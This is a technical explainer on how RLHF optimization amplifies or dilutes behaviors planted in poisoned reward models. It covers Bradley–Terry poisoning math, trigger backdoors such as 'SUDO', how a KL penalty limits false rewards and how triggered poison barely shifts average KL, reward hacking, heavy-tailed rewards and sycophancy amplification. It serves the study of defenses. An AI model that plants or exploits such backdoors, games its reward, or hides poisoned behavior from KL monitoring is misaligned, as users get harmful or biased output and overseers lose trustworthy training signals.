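# How policy optimization amplifies or dilutes a corrupted reward model

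## How a corrupted reward reaches a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers first fit a reward model to those judgements so that it can score any response, then optimize the language model to produce responses that score highly. The judgements often come from contractors, public datasets or users, so an outsider has a chance to insert false ones. The result is a poisoned reward model, which gives extra points (a false reward) to a target behavior the attacker wants, such as compliance with harmful requests or praise for a brand.

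Users never see the reward model's score, so the corruption reaches them only if optimization changes the text the trained model writes. Optimization can make the target behavior far more common than before or leave it about as rare.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the process in three steps. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained language model to imitate example responses by minimizing −log π(y | x) over the examples, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over responses is called a policy. The model before any optimization for reward is the reference policy, and developers keep a frozen copy of it for comparison.

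The second step needs preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt x and two responses, of which an annotator marks one as preferred (y⁺) and the other as rejected (y⁻). The reward model r is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. It learns from the pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

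P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

When the reward model scores two responses equally, it gives the preferred one a 50% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If an attacker swaps the labels on that pair, the loss for the same scores rises to 2.13, and training pushes the gap in the opposite direction.

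*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) derives how a flipped label changes the training gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ, where Δ is the score gap, is σ(Δ) − 1 under the original label and σ(Δ) under the flipped one. A flip therefore raises the derivative by exactly 1, whatever the size of the gap.

Poisoned comparisons have the most effect where there is little honest data. Suppose a share q of the comparisons between two kinds of response favors the attacker's kind. The average loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = q, where Δ is now the attacker's lead, so the fitted lead is log(q / (1 − q)). This is zero when q is 50%, about 2.2 points at 90%, and grows without limit as q approaches 100%. An attacker who adds a rare word to every poisoned prompt controls nearly all the comparisons that contain the word, even if they make up only 1% of the dataset. In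 practice the lead stays finite, partly because developers commonly train on the preference data for only one pass.

### Three routes from score to output

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so developers limit how far optimization may carry the policy from its starting point. They measure the distance by KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence):

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over responses y

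The KL divergence of an optimized policy from its reference policy is the average, over the optimized policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical policies are 0 nats apart. If the reference policy shows some behavior in 1% of its responses and the optimized policy shows it in 50%, and the relative probabilities of responses are unchanged both among those that show the behavior and among those that don't, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.50 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log(0.50 / 0.99), or about 1.61 nats.

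The KL-penalized objective charges the policy for that distance:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts and the responses that the policy π samples for them. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. At β = 0.5, the penalty for moving from 1% to 50% is about 0.8 points per response, so the move improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than that.

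Proximal policy optimization (PPO) optimizes this objective in small steps. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a separate network, the value function, predicts the expected reward. The advantage is the response's reward minus that prediction. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in the response, and a negative one lowers it. PPO also compares each token's new probability with its probability when it was sampled, and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio passes 1 + ε or 1 − ε in the intended direction, which is a 20% change when ε = 0.2. PPO implementations normally subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing the advantage.

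Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes PPO's value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO clips as PPO does and usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term. It became popular for reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer instead of a reward model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang et al., 2026) excludes GRPO from its experiments on the grounds that it is robust to poisoned preference data. That reason applies to GRPO with rule-based rewards. Lambert notes that GRPO also works with a learned reward model, and if that model is poisoned, GRPO receives false rewards just as PPO would.

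The simplest form of best-of-n involves no training. The policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the top response for each prompt, then repeat the process with the new policy. Neither version uses a KL penalty, and n controls the optimization pressure instead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats n and the inverse of the penalty strength as the same kind of control, since increasing either shifts probability toward high-scoring responses within the reference policy's own distribution.

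On each of these routes, the policy writes the text. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out that an attacker can therefore supply prompts but can neither choose nor mislabel the responses that the policy generates during optimization. The reward model labels those responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, so poisoned pairs affect the policy directly.

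### Ordinary error, poison and triggers

Reward models make mistakes even when no one has attacked them. On clean data, Rando and Tramèr's 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the annotators on 73% of test pairs, on par with the best results for that dataset. Some of the remaining 27% is probably disagreement among the annotators. A reward model is also trained on responses from an earlier policy, so its scores become less reliable as optimization moves the current policy away from those responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) sets out to analyze this feedback loop. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

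Poisoning introduces a deliberate error that points the same way in every poisoned pair, concerns one behavior, and can leave the rest of the reward model intact. With 10% of its training pairs poisoned, the same 7-billion-parameter model still agreed with the annotators on 74% of ordinary test pairs. A consistent error that nobody planted can reach the policy in the same way, because optimization does not depend on whether the error was deliberate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyzes one such case theoretically, in which the raters' state systematically shifts their labels. The shift enters the reward model through the Bradley–Terry fit and then changes the relative odds of responses in the optimized policy.

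Many attacks tie the target behavior to a trigger, a phrase in the prompt meant to activate it. Rando and Tramèr appended the word "SUDO" to a subset of prompts and swapped the labels there, so that the harmful response should outscore the harmless one only when the word is present. Other attacks use no trigger. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues aimed to make a model mention a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola, in a chosen tone.

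Any prompt can earn the false reward unless the corruption depends on a trigger, in which case only prompts containing the trigger can. If developers then optimize on a fresh set of prompts, the policy may never receive the false reward. Rando and Tramèr assume that developers reuse the reward model's prompts for PPO, including the attacker's "SUDO" prompts. Their results depend on this assumption, which they call crucial.

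### Measuring amplification and dilution

Let p₀ be the base rate, the share of the reference policy's responses that show the target behavior, and p₁ the share after optimization. The measure of what optimization did is the ratio of the odds after to the odds before:

odds ratio = ( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) / ( p₀ / (1 − p₀) )

A ratio above 1 is amplification. A ratio close to 1 is dilution if the reward model scores the target behavior above the alternatives. A ratio well below 1 is suppression, which a clean reward model can cause. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the SFT data so that a trigger phrase produced harmful answers more than 90% of the time, and PPO with a clean reward model then reduced that rate to near zero.

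*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports results we can apply the formula to. The starting policy's biased responses also tended to be its better ones, so a reward model trained on quality judgements rewarded the bias too. Best-of-n raised the share of biased responses from 0.20 at n = 1 to 0.60 at n = 16, so the odds rose from 0.25 to 1.5, a ratio of 6. Fine-tuning with either PPO or DPO raised the share from 0.194 to 1.00, where the odds have no finite value, so we can conclude only that every sampled response was biased.

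Odds are preferable to plain rates because rates have a ceiling. A behavior that starts at 50% can at most double. Multiplying the odds by 10 raises a behavior from 50% to 91%, or from 0.1% to 1%. These changes look very different, but the push is the same. The KL-penalized objective also works on odds, since its ideal solution multiplies the relative odds of two responses by a factor that depends on their score gap and on β, not on how common either was.

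The "before" measurement has to come from the reference policy that the developers actually optimized, on the same prompts, trigger included. Attackers may also reach the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. Rando and Tramèr, and also Baumgärtner and colleagues, poisoned both the SFT data and the preference pairs in their main experiments. Using a clean model as the baseline would attribute to policy optimization changes that SFT had already caused.

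Reports of poisoning often compare the rate of the target behavior in the final model with the poisoned fraction, the share of preference pairs that the attacker controls. This comparison helps estimate how much data an attacker must poison, but it reveals little about the effect of optimization, which depends on how often the reference policy already showed the behavior. Suppose that 5% of the pairs are poisoned and 20% of the final responses show the target behavior, a fourfold ratio. If the reference policy's rate was already 20%, optimization did not change it; if it was 0.1%, optimization raised the odds about 250-fold. The poisoned fraction also depends on which examples are counted in the denominator. Sanderson and colleagues needed to poison 2% of the refusal examples in their SFT data to plant the trigger, which is 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the whole set.

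The reward model's error rate is also misleading because it depends only on how the model ranks responses, while the optimizer responds to the size of the score gaps. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) illustrates this with the KL-penalized objective, where multiplying every score by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way, and have the same error rate, but still produce different policies.

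Test-set errors also concern responses that somebody else wrote, and a model that ranks such a response highly may not produce it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows this gap within a single network. After DPO with 10% poisoned pairs, a Pythia model gave the attacker's response the higher probability on 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model did so on 99.6%, up from 1.3%. On new prompts, both models generated the attacker's kind of response much less reliably. A separate reward model adds another stage between ranking and generation. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* does not extend its guarantees across that stage, because the outcome may depend on the optimizer, the KL penalty and the policy class.

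### Two findings that point in opposite directions

Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning 0.5% of pairs was enough to corrupt a reward model, but the backdoor (the behavior tied to the trigger) survived PPO only when about 5% were poisoned. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned 1–5% of pairs and found that, in most of the cases they tried, the share of responses the attacker wanted kept growing over three rounds of best-of-n training.

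The two experiments differ in the optimizer, the use of a trigger, the language model, and how far the target behavior is from what that model would write anyway, any of which could affect the results. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted the responses that showed the target behavior after SFT and after each round, so the odds before and after optimization can be computed from their results. Rando and Tramèr instead scored the final models' responses with a clean reward model, which measures how harmful the responses were on average but gives no rate from which to compute an odds ratio.

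## What a KL penalty does to a falsely rewarded behavior

Rando and Tramèr needed ten times as much poisoned data to carry a backdoor through PPO as to plant it in the reward model. A KL penalty is one factor that can limit how much a corrupted reward changes the policy. Its ideal effect is easy to calculate because the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution.

### The exact optimum

Take one prompt x, and suppose the policy can put any probabilities at all on the responses to it. Consider this distribution:

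π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the definition for the reward gives r = β · (log π* − log π_ref + log Z). Substitute that into the objective, and the log π_ref terms cancel:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

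Only the KL(π ‖ π*) term on the right-hand side depends on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the single best policy. Lambert derives the same result.

This reweighting is called exponential tilting. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory, where Todorov and Kappen arrived at it independently in the 2000s, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Some papers, including *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. In all the numbers below, β is the penalty strength itself.

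The normalizer Z(x) drops out when we compare two responses to the same prompt:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain reward hacking in image generators. If the reward model scores a worse image above a better one, tilting shifts probability toward the worse image. If two images score the same but the reference policy almost never produces one of them, the penalty keeps that image rare, whether it is good or bad.

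### How far a rare behavior moves

Now let the target behavior have base rate p, and let the poisoned reward model score every target response D points above every other response. Tilting multiplies each target response by the same extra factor, so

odds after = odds before × exp( D / β )

With a base rate of 0.1%, the starting odds are about 0.001. If D/β = 2, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, and the behavior appears in 0.7% of responses. If D/β = 7, the odds rise by a factor of about 1,100, and the behavior appears in 52% of responses. The table gives the share of responses that show the behavior at the optimum.

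| D/β | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 4 | 74% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 98% | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 96% | 2% |
| 14 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 55% |

The behavior reaches half of all responses when D/β equals log((1 − p)/p), which is 6.9 for a base rate of 0.1%. Each further tenfold drop in the base rate raises the D/β an attacker needs by 2.3. Near that threshold, the behavior's frequency is very sensitive to β. Halving β when D/β is 4 takes the 0.1% behavior from 5% to 75% of responses. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about reward training in general, noting that a behavior unlikely under the reference policy can seem to appear suddenly even though the tilt has been growing smoothly.

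Well below the threshold, the optimal policy stays close to the reference policy. *SAGE* (2026) proves a bound for the case where only a rare set of outputs earns any reward. The probability of any event changes by at most (exp(R/β) − 1) · p between the two policies, where R is the largest reward and p is the reference policy's probability of producing an output in the rare set. For p = 0.1% and R/β = 2, the bound is 0.64 percentage points and the actual change is 0.63. At R/β = 7 the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the change.

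If 90% of the comparisons favor the attacker's kind of response, the Bradley–Terry fit gives that kind a lead of D = 2.2 points. At β = 1, tilting multiplies the behavior's odds by 9, the same 9-to-1 odds as in the comparisons. At β = 0.5 the factor is 81, and at β = 0.3 it is about 1,500. The same poisoned data would therefore raise a behavior from 0.1% to 0.9%, 7.5% or 60%, depending only on β, which the developer chose for other reasons. This assumes that the reward model gives the policy's own responses the lead it learned from the data.

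### Competition from good answers

Honest responses don't all score the same. Some are much better than others, and the reward model still recognizes many of them. Let A_in be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's target responses, and A_out the average over all its other responses. At the optimum, the target responses have total weight p · A_in and the others (1 − p) · A_out, so

log-odds after − log-odds before = log A_in − log A_out

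*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that a behavior's probability on a prompt rises exactly when A_in is larger than A_out.

In the earlier example, where the behavior starts at 0.1% and D/β = 7, it ends at 8% instead of 52% if 1% of the honest responses score as high as the poisoned ones. This is because A_out rises from 1 to about 12, which lowers the odds multiplier from 1,100 to 92. Harmful responses may also need more false reward. If an honest reward model would score them 3 points below a refusal, the first 3 points of false reward only bring them level with the refusal.

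Because the averages are exponential, the highest scores count for more as β falls. Suppose the poisoned responses all score 2 points above the average honest response, and the honest scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The shift in log-odds is then 2/β − 1/(2β²). At β = 0.5 the odds of the behavior grow about sevenfold. At β = 0.25 the shift is zero, so the behavior is as common as before despite its 2-point advantage in average score. At β = 0.2 its odds fall to about a twelfth of their starting value. Loosening the penalty first raises the odds and then lowers them, because the policy moves toward exceptional honest answers that outscore the poisoned ones, though a real run may never find answers that good. If the poisoned responses' honest scores vary as much as the other responses' scores, and the poison adds D on top, the two spreads cancel and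 the shift is D/β again.

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so only the average scores matter and the direction of the shift is easy to measure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia) sampled 64 responses per prompt that agreed with a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The paper also found that a PPO-trained model agreed with users' mistakes more often than the SFT model it came from.

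The same paper derives the smallest correction that stops the amplification. The developer subtracts β · log(A_in / A_out) from the score of every target response, which returns the behavior to its base rate while keeping the policy as close as possible to the uncorrected optimum. For a constant false reward, the correction is D. Applying it requires a reliable detector for the behavior, but a developer whose reward model has been poisoned usually doesn't know which behavior to detect.

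### Each prompt has its own optimum

The objective is an average over prompts, so if the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt independently, the optimum solves each prompt separately. A prompt's frequency scales its reward and its KL penalty equally, so it cancels out. A behavior falsely rewarded only when a trigger appears, whether in 5% of prompts or 0.05%, therefore gets the same multiplier exp(D/β) on those prompts as it would if it were falsely rewarded on every prompt.

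The average KL divergence can hide a large change in behavior on a small share of prompts. Raising a behavior's probability from 0.1% to 52% adds 2.9 nats on each prompt where it happens, but if only 5% of prompts contain the trigger, the average rises by about 0.15 nats. Lambert notes that researchers follow the KL divergence closely during training, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. An extra 0.15 nats would not suggest either problem. Listing the KL divergence for each prompt would be more informative, though the triggered prompts would stand out only if the ordinary ones varied by much less than 3 nats.

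### KL targets, resets and no penalty at all

Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes. Multiplying every score by a constant then changes nothing, because β scales by the same factor. The effect of a false reward therefore depends on its size relative to the spread of honest scores.

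A higher KL target makes a trigger more effective. Suppose honest scores are normally distributed on every prompt with a standard deviation of 1 point, whether or not a response shows the poisoned behavior. The poison adds D = 1.75 points to that behavior, which has a base rate of 0.1%. With a KL coefficient of β, tilting toward the honest scores uses 1/(2β²) nats per prompt. A target of 2 nats therefore gives β = 0.5 and D/β = 3.5, which raises the behavior's rate to about 3%. A target of 8 nats gives β = 0.25 and D/β = 7, which raises it to about 52%.

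At that higher target, the behavior's final rate depends heavily on whether the attack uses a trigger. With a trigger in 5% of prompts, the poison adds about 0.14 nats to the average KL, β hardly moves, and the behavior reaches 51% on triggered prompts. Without a trigger, the poison adds KL on every prompt, so the controller has to raise β to about 0.28 to stay on target, and the behavior stops at about a third of responses. A KL target therefore partly limits an untriggered attack, because the attack itself raises β, whereas under a triggered attack β is set mostly by the prompts without the trigger.

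Some developers also reset the reference policy to a recent copy of the current policy during training. He et al. do this to keep an outdated reference from slowing the training of their image generators. The tilts compound with each reset. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k successive rounds at strength β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. With D/β = 2 in each round, the behavior's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.7%, 5%, 29% and then 75%. The KL divergence from each round's own reference stays below half a nat, but the final policy is 4.6 nats from the original one. In the paper's experiments, resets and a smaller β gave equivalent reward model scores, but resets gave significantly higher true quality, which the formula doesn't explain.

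*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if β is zero, the optimum consists only of the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce at all. A poisoned response would get all the probability if it beat the best honest answer by a hundredth of a point, and none if it fell short by the same amount. The size of the false reward would matter only in determining which response scores highest, and the base rate would not matter.

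No real run gets that far, so without a penalty the result depends on the path that training takes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies that path for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The paper's checker accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Under gradient ascent with no KL penalty, wrong answers can become a larger share of accepted responses for two reasons. The more common they already are, the more of the gradient they supply. The update that separates correct answers from rejected ones may also favor wrong accepted answers over correct ones. The paper's simulations all started with two thirds of responses accepted and 30% of those wrong, and differed only in the features of the rejected responses. Accuracy rose throughout in one setting and soon began to fall in another.

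A penalty restores the formula but doesn't distinguish correct accepted answers from wrong ones. Moya and colleagues prove that no method that relies only on the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer wrong accepted answers without losing correct ones. The training record would be the same if the correct and wrong accepted answers were swapped, so any correction that helps in one case does harm in the other. The same reasoning applies informally to a poisoned reward model, since its scores don't show which points are false. A developer needs outside information, such as human audits of high-scoring responses.

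### Training that stops before the optimum

PPO only approximates the tilted policy, and it usually stops early. The effect of stopping early is simplest for an idealized optimizer that, at each small step, multiplies every response's probability by an exponential of its penalized reward. Each step closes the same fraction of the remaining log-odds distance to the tilted policy, so stopping early gives exactly the optimum for a larger β. If the optimizer stops halfway to a log-odds shift of 7, the behavior that started at 0.1% reaches 3% instead of 52%. Ordinary policy-gradient steps raise rare behaviors even more slowly, because each update depends on how often the policy samples the behavior.

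A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes its answers to others. Like early stopping, this can make the result depart from the formula. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measured the consequences in a two-layer transformer small enough that every response's probability could be calculated. The model was trained to multiply single digits on 64 prompts, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer per prompt. Both earned the same reward, so the formula predicts that tilting leaves their ratio unchanged. Wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted responses at the start.

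Without a KL penalty, the result depended on how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer. When each prompt accepted a different one, the share of wrong answers fell to 2.5%. When all 64 prompts accepted the same one, the share averaged 16%, with individual runs ending between 2% and 56%. At a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer grew in all ten runs, and its share of accepted responses rose by 60 percentage points on average. This happened because the prompts shared weights, so training on one prompt made an answer more or less likely on all of them, depending on whether that prompt accepted it. Giving each prompt its own copy of the network removed the dependence on the number of accepting prompts.

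In the case with different wrong answers, training without a KL penalty reduced the wrong share. Adding a penalty with β = 0.3 brought the share back to its starting value, as the formula predicts, and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%.

A triggered attack resembles the case where the checker accepts the wrong answer on only a few prompts. The reward model favors the target behavior on triggered prompts and penalizes it on all the others, and the shared weights could carry that penalty over to the triggered ones. If so, a triggered attack would do worse than the prompt-by-prompt formula predicts, and an attack without a trigger would do better. Li and colleagues also found that the downward push was weak when the starting model already gave the wrong answer mainly on the prompts where the checker accepted it. An attacker who also poisons the SFT data, as Rando and Tramèr did, creates a starting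 model of that kind. This evidence comes from a network with about 100,000 parameters and a pass-or-fail checker, so it gives reason to expect triggered and untriggered poison to behave differently in large models, but it doesn't show by how much.

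## When false rewards are large enough to defeat the KL penalty

The exponentially tilted optimum exists only if its normalizer Z(x) is finite. It is finite when false rewards amount to a few points. If enormous scores are not rare enough, Z(x) is infinite however large β is, and the KL penalty no longer limits how much reward a policy can collect.

### Light and heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than e^(−st) for every positive s. All other distributions are light-tailed, including the normal and the exponential. In *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), 10,000 draws from a normal distribution spanned less than 10, while 10,000 draws from the heavy-tailed Lomax distribution included values around 400.

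A reward model's score can be written as U = V + X, where V is the response's true quality and X is the error. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one of them usually accounts for almost all of it. If the error has the heavier tail, very high scores are therefore nearly all error.

A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so their scores have a maximum and aren't strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues use the term for scores that reach large values and follow a heavy-tailed curve over their range.

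### The price of a rare response

Suppose the reference policy produces some set of responses with probability q, and the optimized policy raises this to a without changing anything else. If a is small but much larger than q, the KL divergence is about

cost ≈ a · log(a / q)

The KL penalty grows only logarithmically with a response's rarity under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in a billion samples. Raising its probability to 1% adds 0.01 × log(10⁷), or 0.16 nats, to the KL divergence. If the response scores 1,000 points above an ordinary one, the average reward rises by 10 points, while the penalty at β = 1 is 0.16. If the response were a billion times rarer still, the penalty would be only 0.37. Raising a response's probability from q to a increases the objective whenever its extra score exceeds β · log(a/q).

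Whether false rewards defeat the KL penalty then depends on how rare the high-scoring responses are. If the policy gives a total probability of 10/t to responses that score above t, the average reward rises by roughly 10 points or more. The table gives the resulting KL divergence in nats for a heavy tail, where the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and for an exponential tail, where it is e^(−t).

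| Score threshold t | Probability a | Cost, heavy tail | Cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.16 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can gain the same 10 points with almost no KL divergence by exploiting rarer and larger scores. With the exponential tail, this strategy still requires about 10 nats. The minimum KL divergence for a 10-point gain there is 7.6 nats, achieved by tilting the whole distribution. With normally distributed scores, exploiting the extremes requires even more KL divergence.

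### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, some policy reaches any chosen average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They use the construction in the table. Because log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, the KL term (c/t) log(1/q) approaches zero as t grows. The result applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text, so a policy can reweight whole responses by a factor that depends only on their scores. The KL divergence between the policies is then no larger than the divergence between their score distributions.

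For light-tailed quantities, by contrast, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average, and the change goes to zero with the divergence. So if the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, policies with a small KL divergence can reach arbitrarily high reward while their true quality is no better than the reference policy's. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

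If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. In the tilting formula, exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), and because X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. Quality therefore rises exactly as it would under a perfect reward model, although some of the policy's KL divergence comes from favoring high error. This holds at every β only if the tails are thinner than exponential, because an exponential tail makes Z(x) infinite once β is small enough.

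The heavy-tail theorem shows that certain policies exist, but training may not find them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both grow, and quality may then grow too. They are more pessimistic about runs that hold KL near a target. Once the reward is already large, a policy can gain more by making its rare hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers, so they expect quality to end up near the reference level. They argue this from a toy model and do not prove it.

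The tail of the error distribution also matters for best-of-n selection. The paper simulated this with artificial quality and error, drawing up to 65,536 samples at a time. With normal error, the quality of the chosen sample rose steadily with n. With lognormal or Student-t error, it rose and then fell, with the decline usually starting between 100 and 1,000 samples. With error from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, quality never rose significantly.

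### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on the random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

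Sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so the team also ran an automated search for token strings that Starling scores highly. Their worked example scored 2.24, against −0.33 for Llama's usual output, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would raise average reward by 0.026 and have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. The gain exceeds the KL penalty only if β is below about 0.002. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it can't rule out a better one.

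To observe this failure, they had to induce it by adding a heavy-tailed bonus to a reward model's score, based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained Pythia 1B on the combined reward using PPO, with a KL target of 0.5 and no reward clipping. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many instances of "the". Later, its responses consisted largely of that word, and the reward passed a billion.

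In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that widely used open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, which mostly agrees with earlier measurements. They also ran an attack in which a policy learned to feed token sequences directly to a Skywork reward model. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier during training, while a second reward model's score for the same outputs rose at first and then declined. So a light tail measured before optimization may not stay light, at least when the policy can submit strings that no ordinary user would.

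Tail estimates are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested toxicity classifiers rather than reward models. A difference in tail shape that looked large with 2,000 prompts shrank about thirtyfold with 30,000. Apparent heavy tails also vanished after Zhou corrected for the classifier's maximum score of 1.

No published measurement of this kind seems to cover a poisoned reward model. The existing tests would probably miss the poison, because random strings almost never contain a trigger. Even on triggered prompts, a fixed bonus of D points for one kind of response adds a second hump to the score distribution rather than a heavy tail.

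### Why poison can do without a heavy tail

The string in the Starling search had a very large KL divergence because Llama would essentially never write it. Compliance with a harmful request, or praise for a brand, is fluent text that the reference policy may produce with probability q of one in a thousand. Making that behavior dominant then requires about log(1/q) = 6.9 nats of KL divergence per response, compared with 1,340 for the string. When β is 0.3, a false reward of about 2 points is enough to offset the resulting penalty. Kwa and colleagues' finding of light-tailed rewards is therefore reassuring about strange, high-scoring gibberish but provides little evidence about poisoning.

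Their favorable theorem doesn't help much either, because it assumes that error is independent of quality. An attacker who poisons a reward model to favor harmful answers deliberately attaches the error to bad responses. Even without an attacker, dependence between error and quality can stop quality from improving. In the paper's example, error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among middling responses, so selecting hard for the score picks middling responses whose errors happen to be high. The paper suggests that some such dependence may explain earlier experiments at OpenAI, in which optimizing against small reward models eventually reduced true quality, although it also allows that those models had heavy-tailed error.

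El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error decides whether over-optimizing a measure is merely useless for the true goal or harmful to it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. It constructs a family of cases with heavy-tailed error in which the expected value of the goal falls to zero as optimization proceeds. Within that family, somewhat lighter tails make it fall faster, so tail heaviness is a poor guide to the damage when the error depends on the goal.

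### How large Bradley–Terry training can make a false reward

The Bradley–Terry loss puts no upper limit on how far a response that always wins can score above the others, as *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) also notes. A trigger that appears only in poisoned pairs can produce such consistent wins.

But the loss slows this growth, because the size of its gradient falls from 0.5 when the scores are level to 0.007 when the attacker's response leads by 5 points. If gradient steps acted directly on the lead, it would grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, and ten times as much training would add only about 2.3 points. A larger poisoned fraction also widens the lead, but nothing here suggests leads of thousands of points on the training pairs.

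A new response can still score higher than every training example if it shows the rewarded feature more strongly than any of them, because the final layer of a reward model is usually linear in the network's learned features. The hand-made bonus for "the" was an extreme case. The data also constrain large score gaps poorly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives an error bound for a score gap that contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one response beats the other. The factor is 4 for an even match and about 100 when one side wins 99% of the time. Bradley–Terry training therefore makes an enormous false reward unlikely on text resembling the poisoned pairs, but does not rule one out elsewhere.

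### What bounding the reward does

Capping every score removes the heavy tail and so prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the policy's average reward instead does not solve the problem, because a few huge scores can still bring the bounded average near its maximum with almost no KL divergence.

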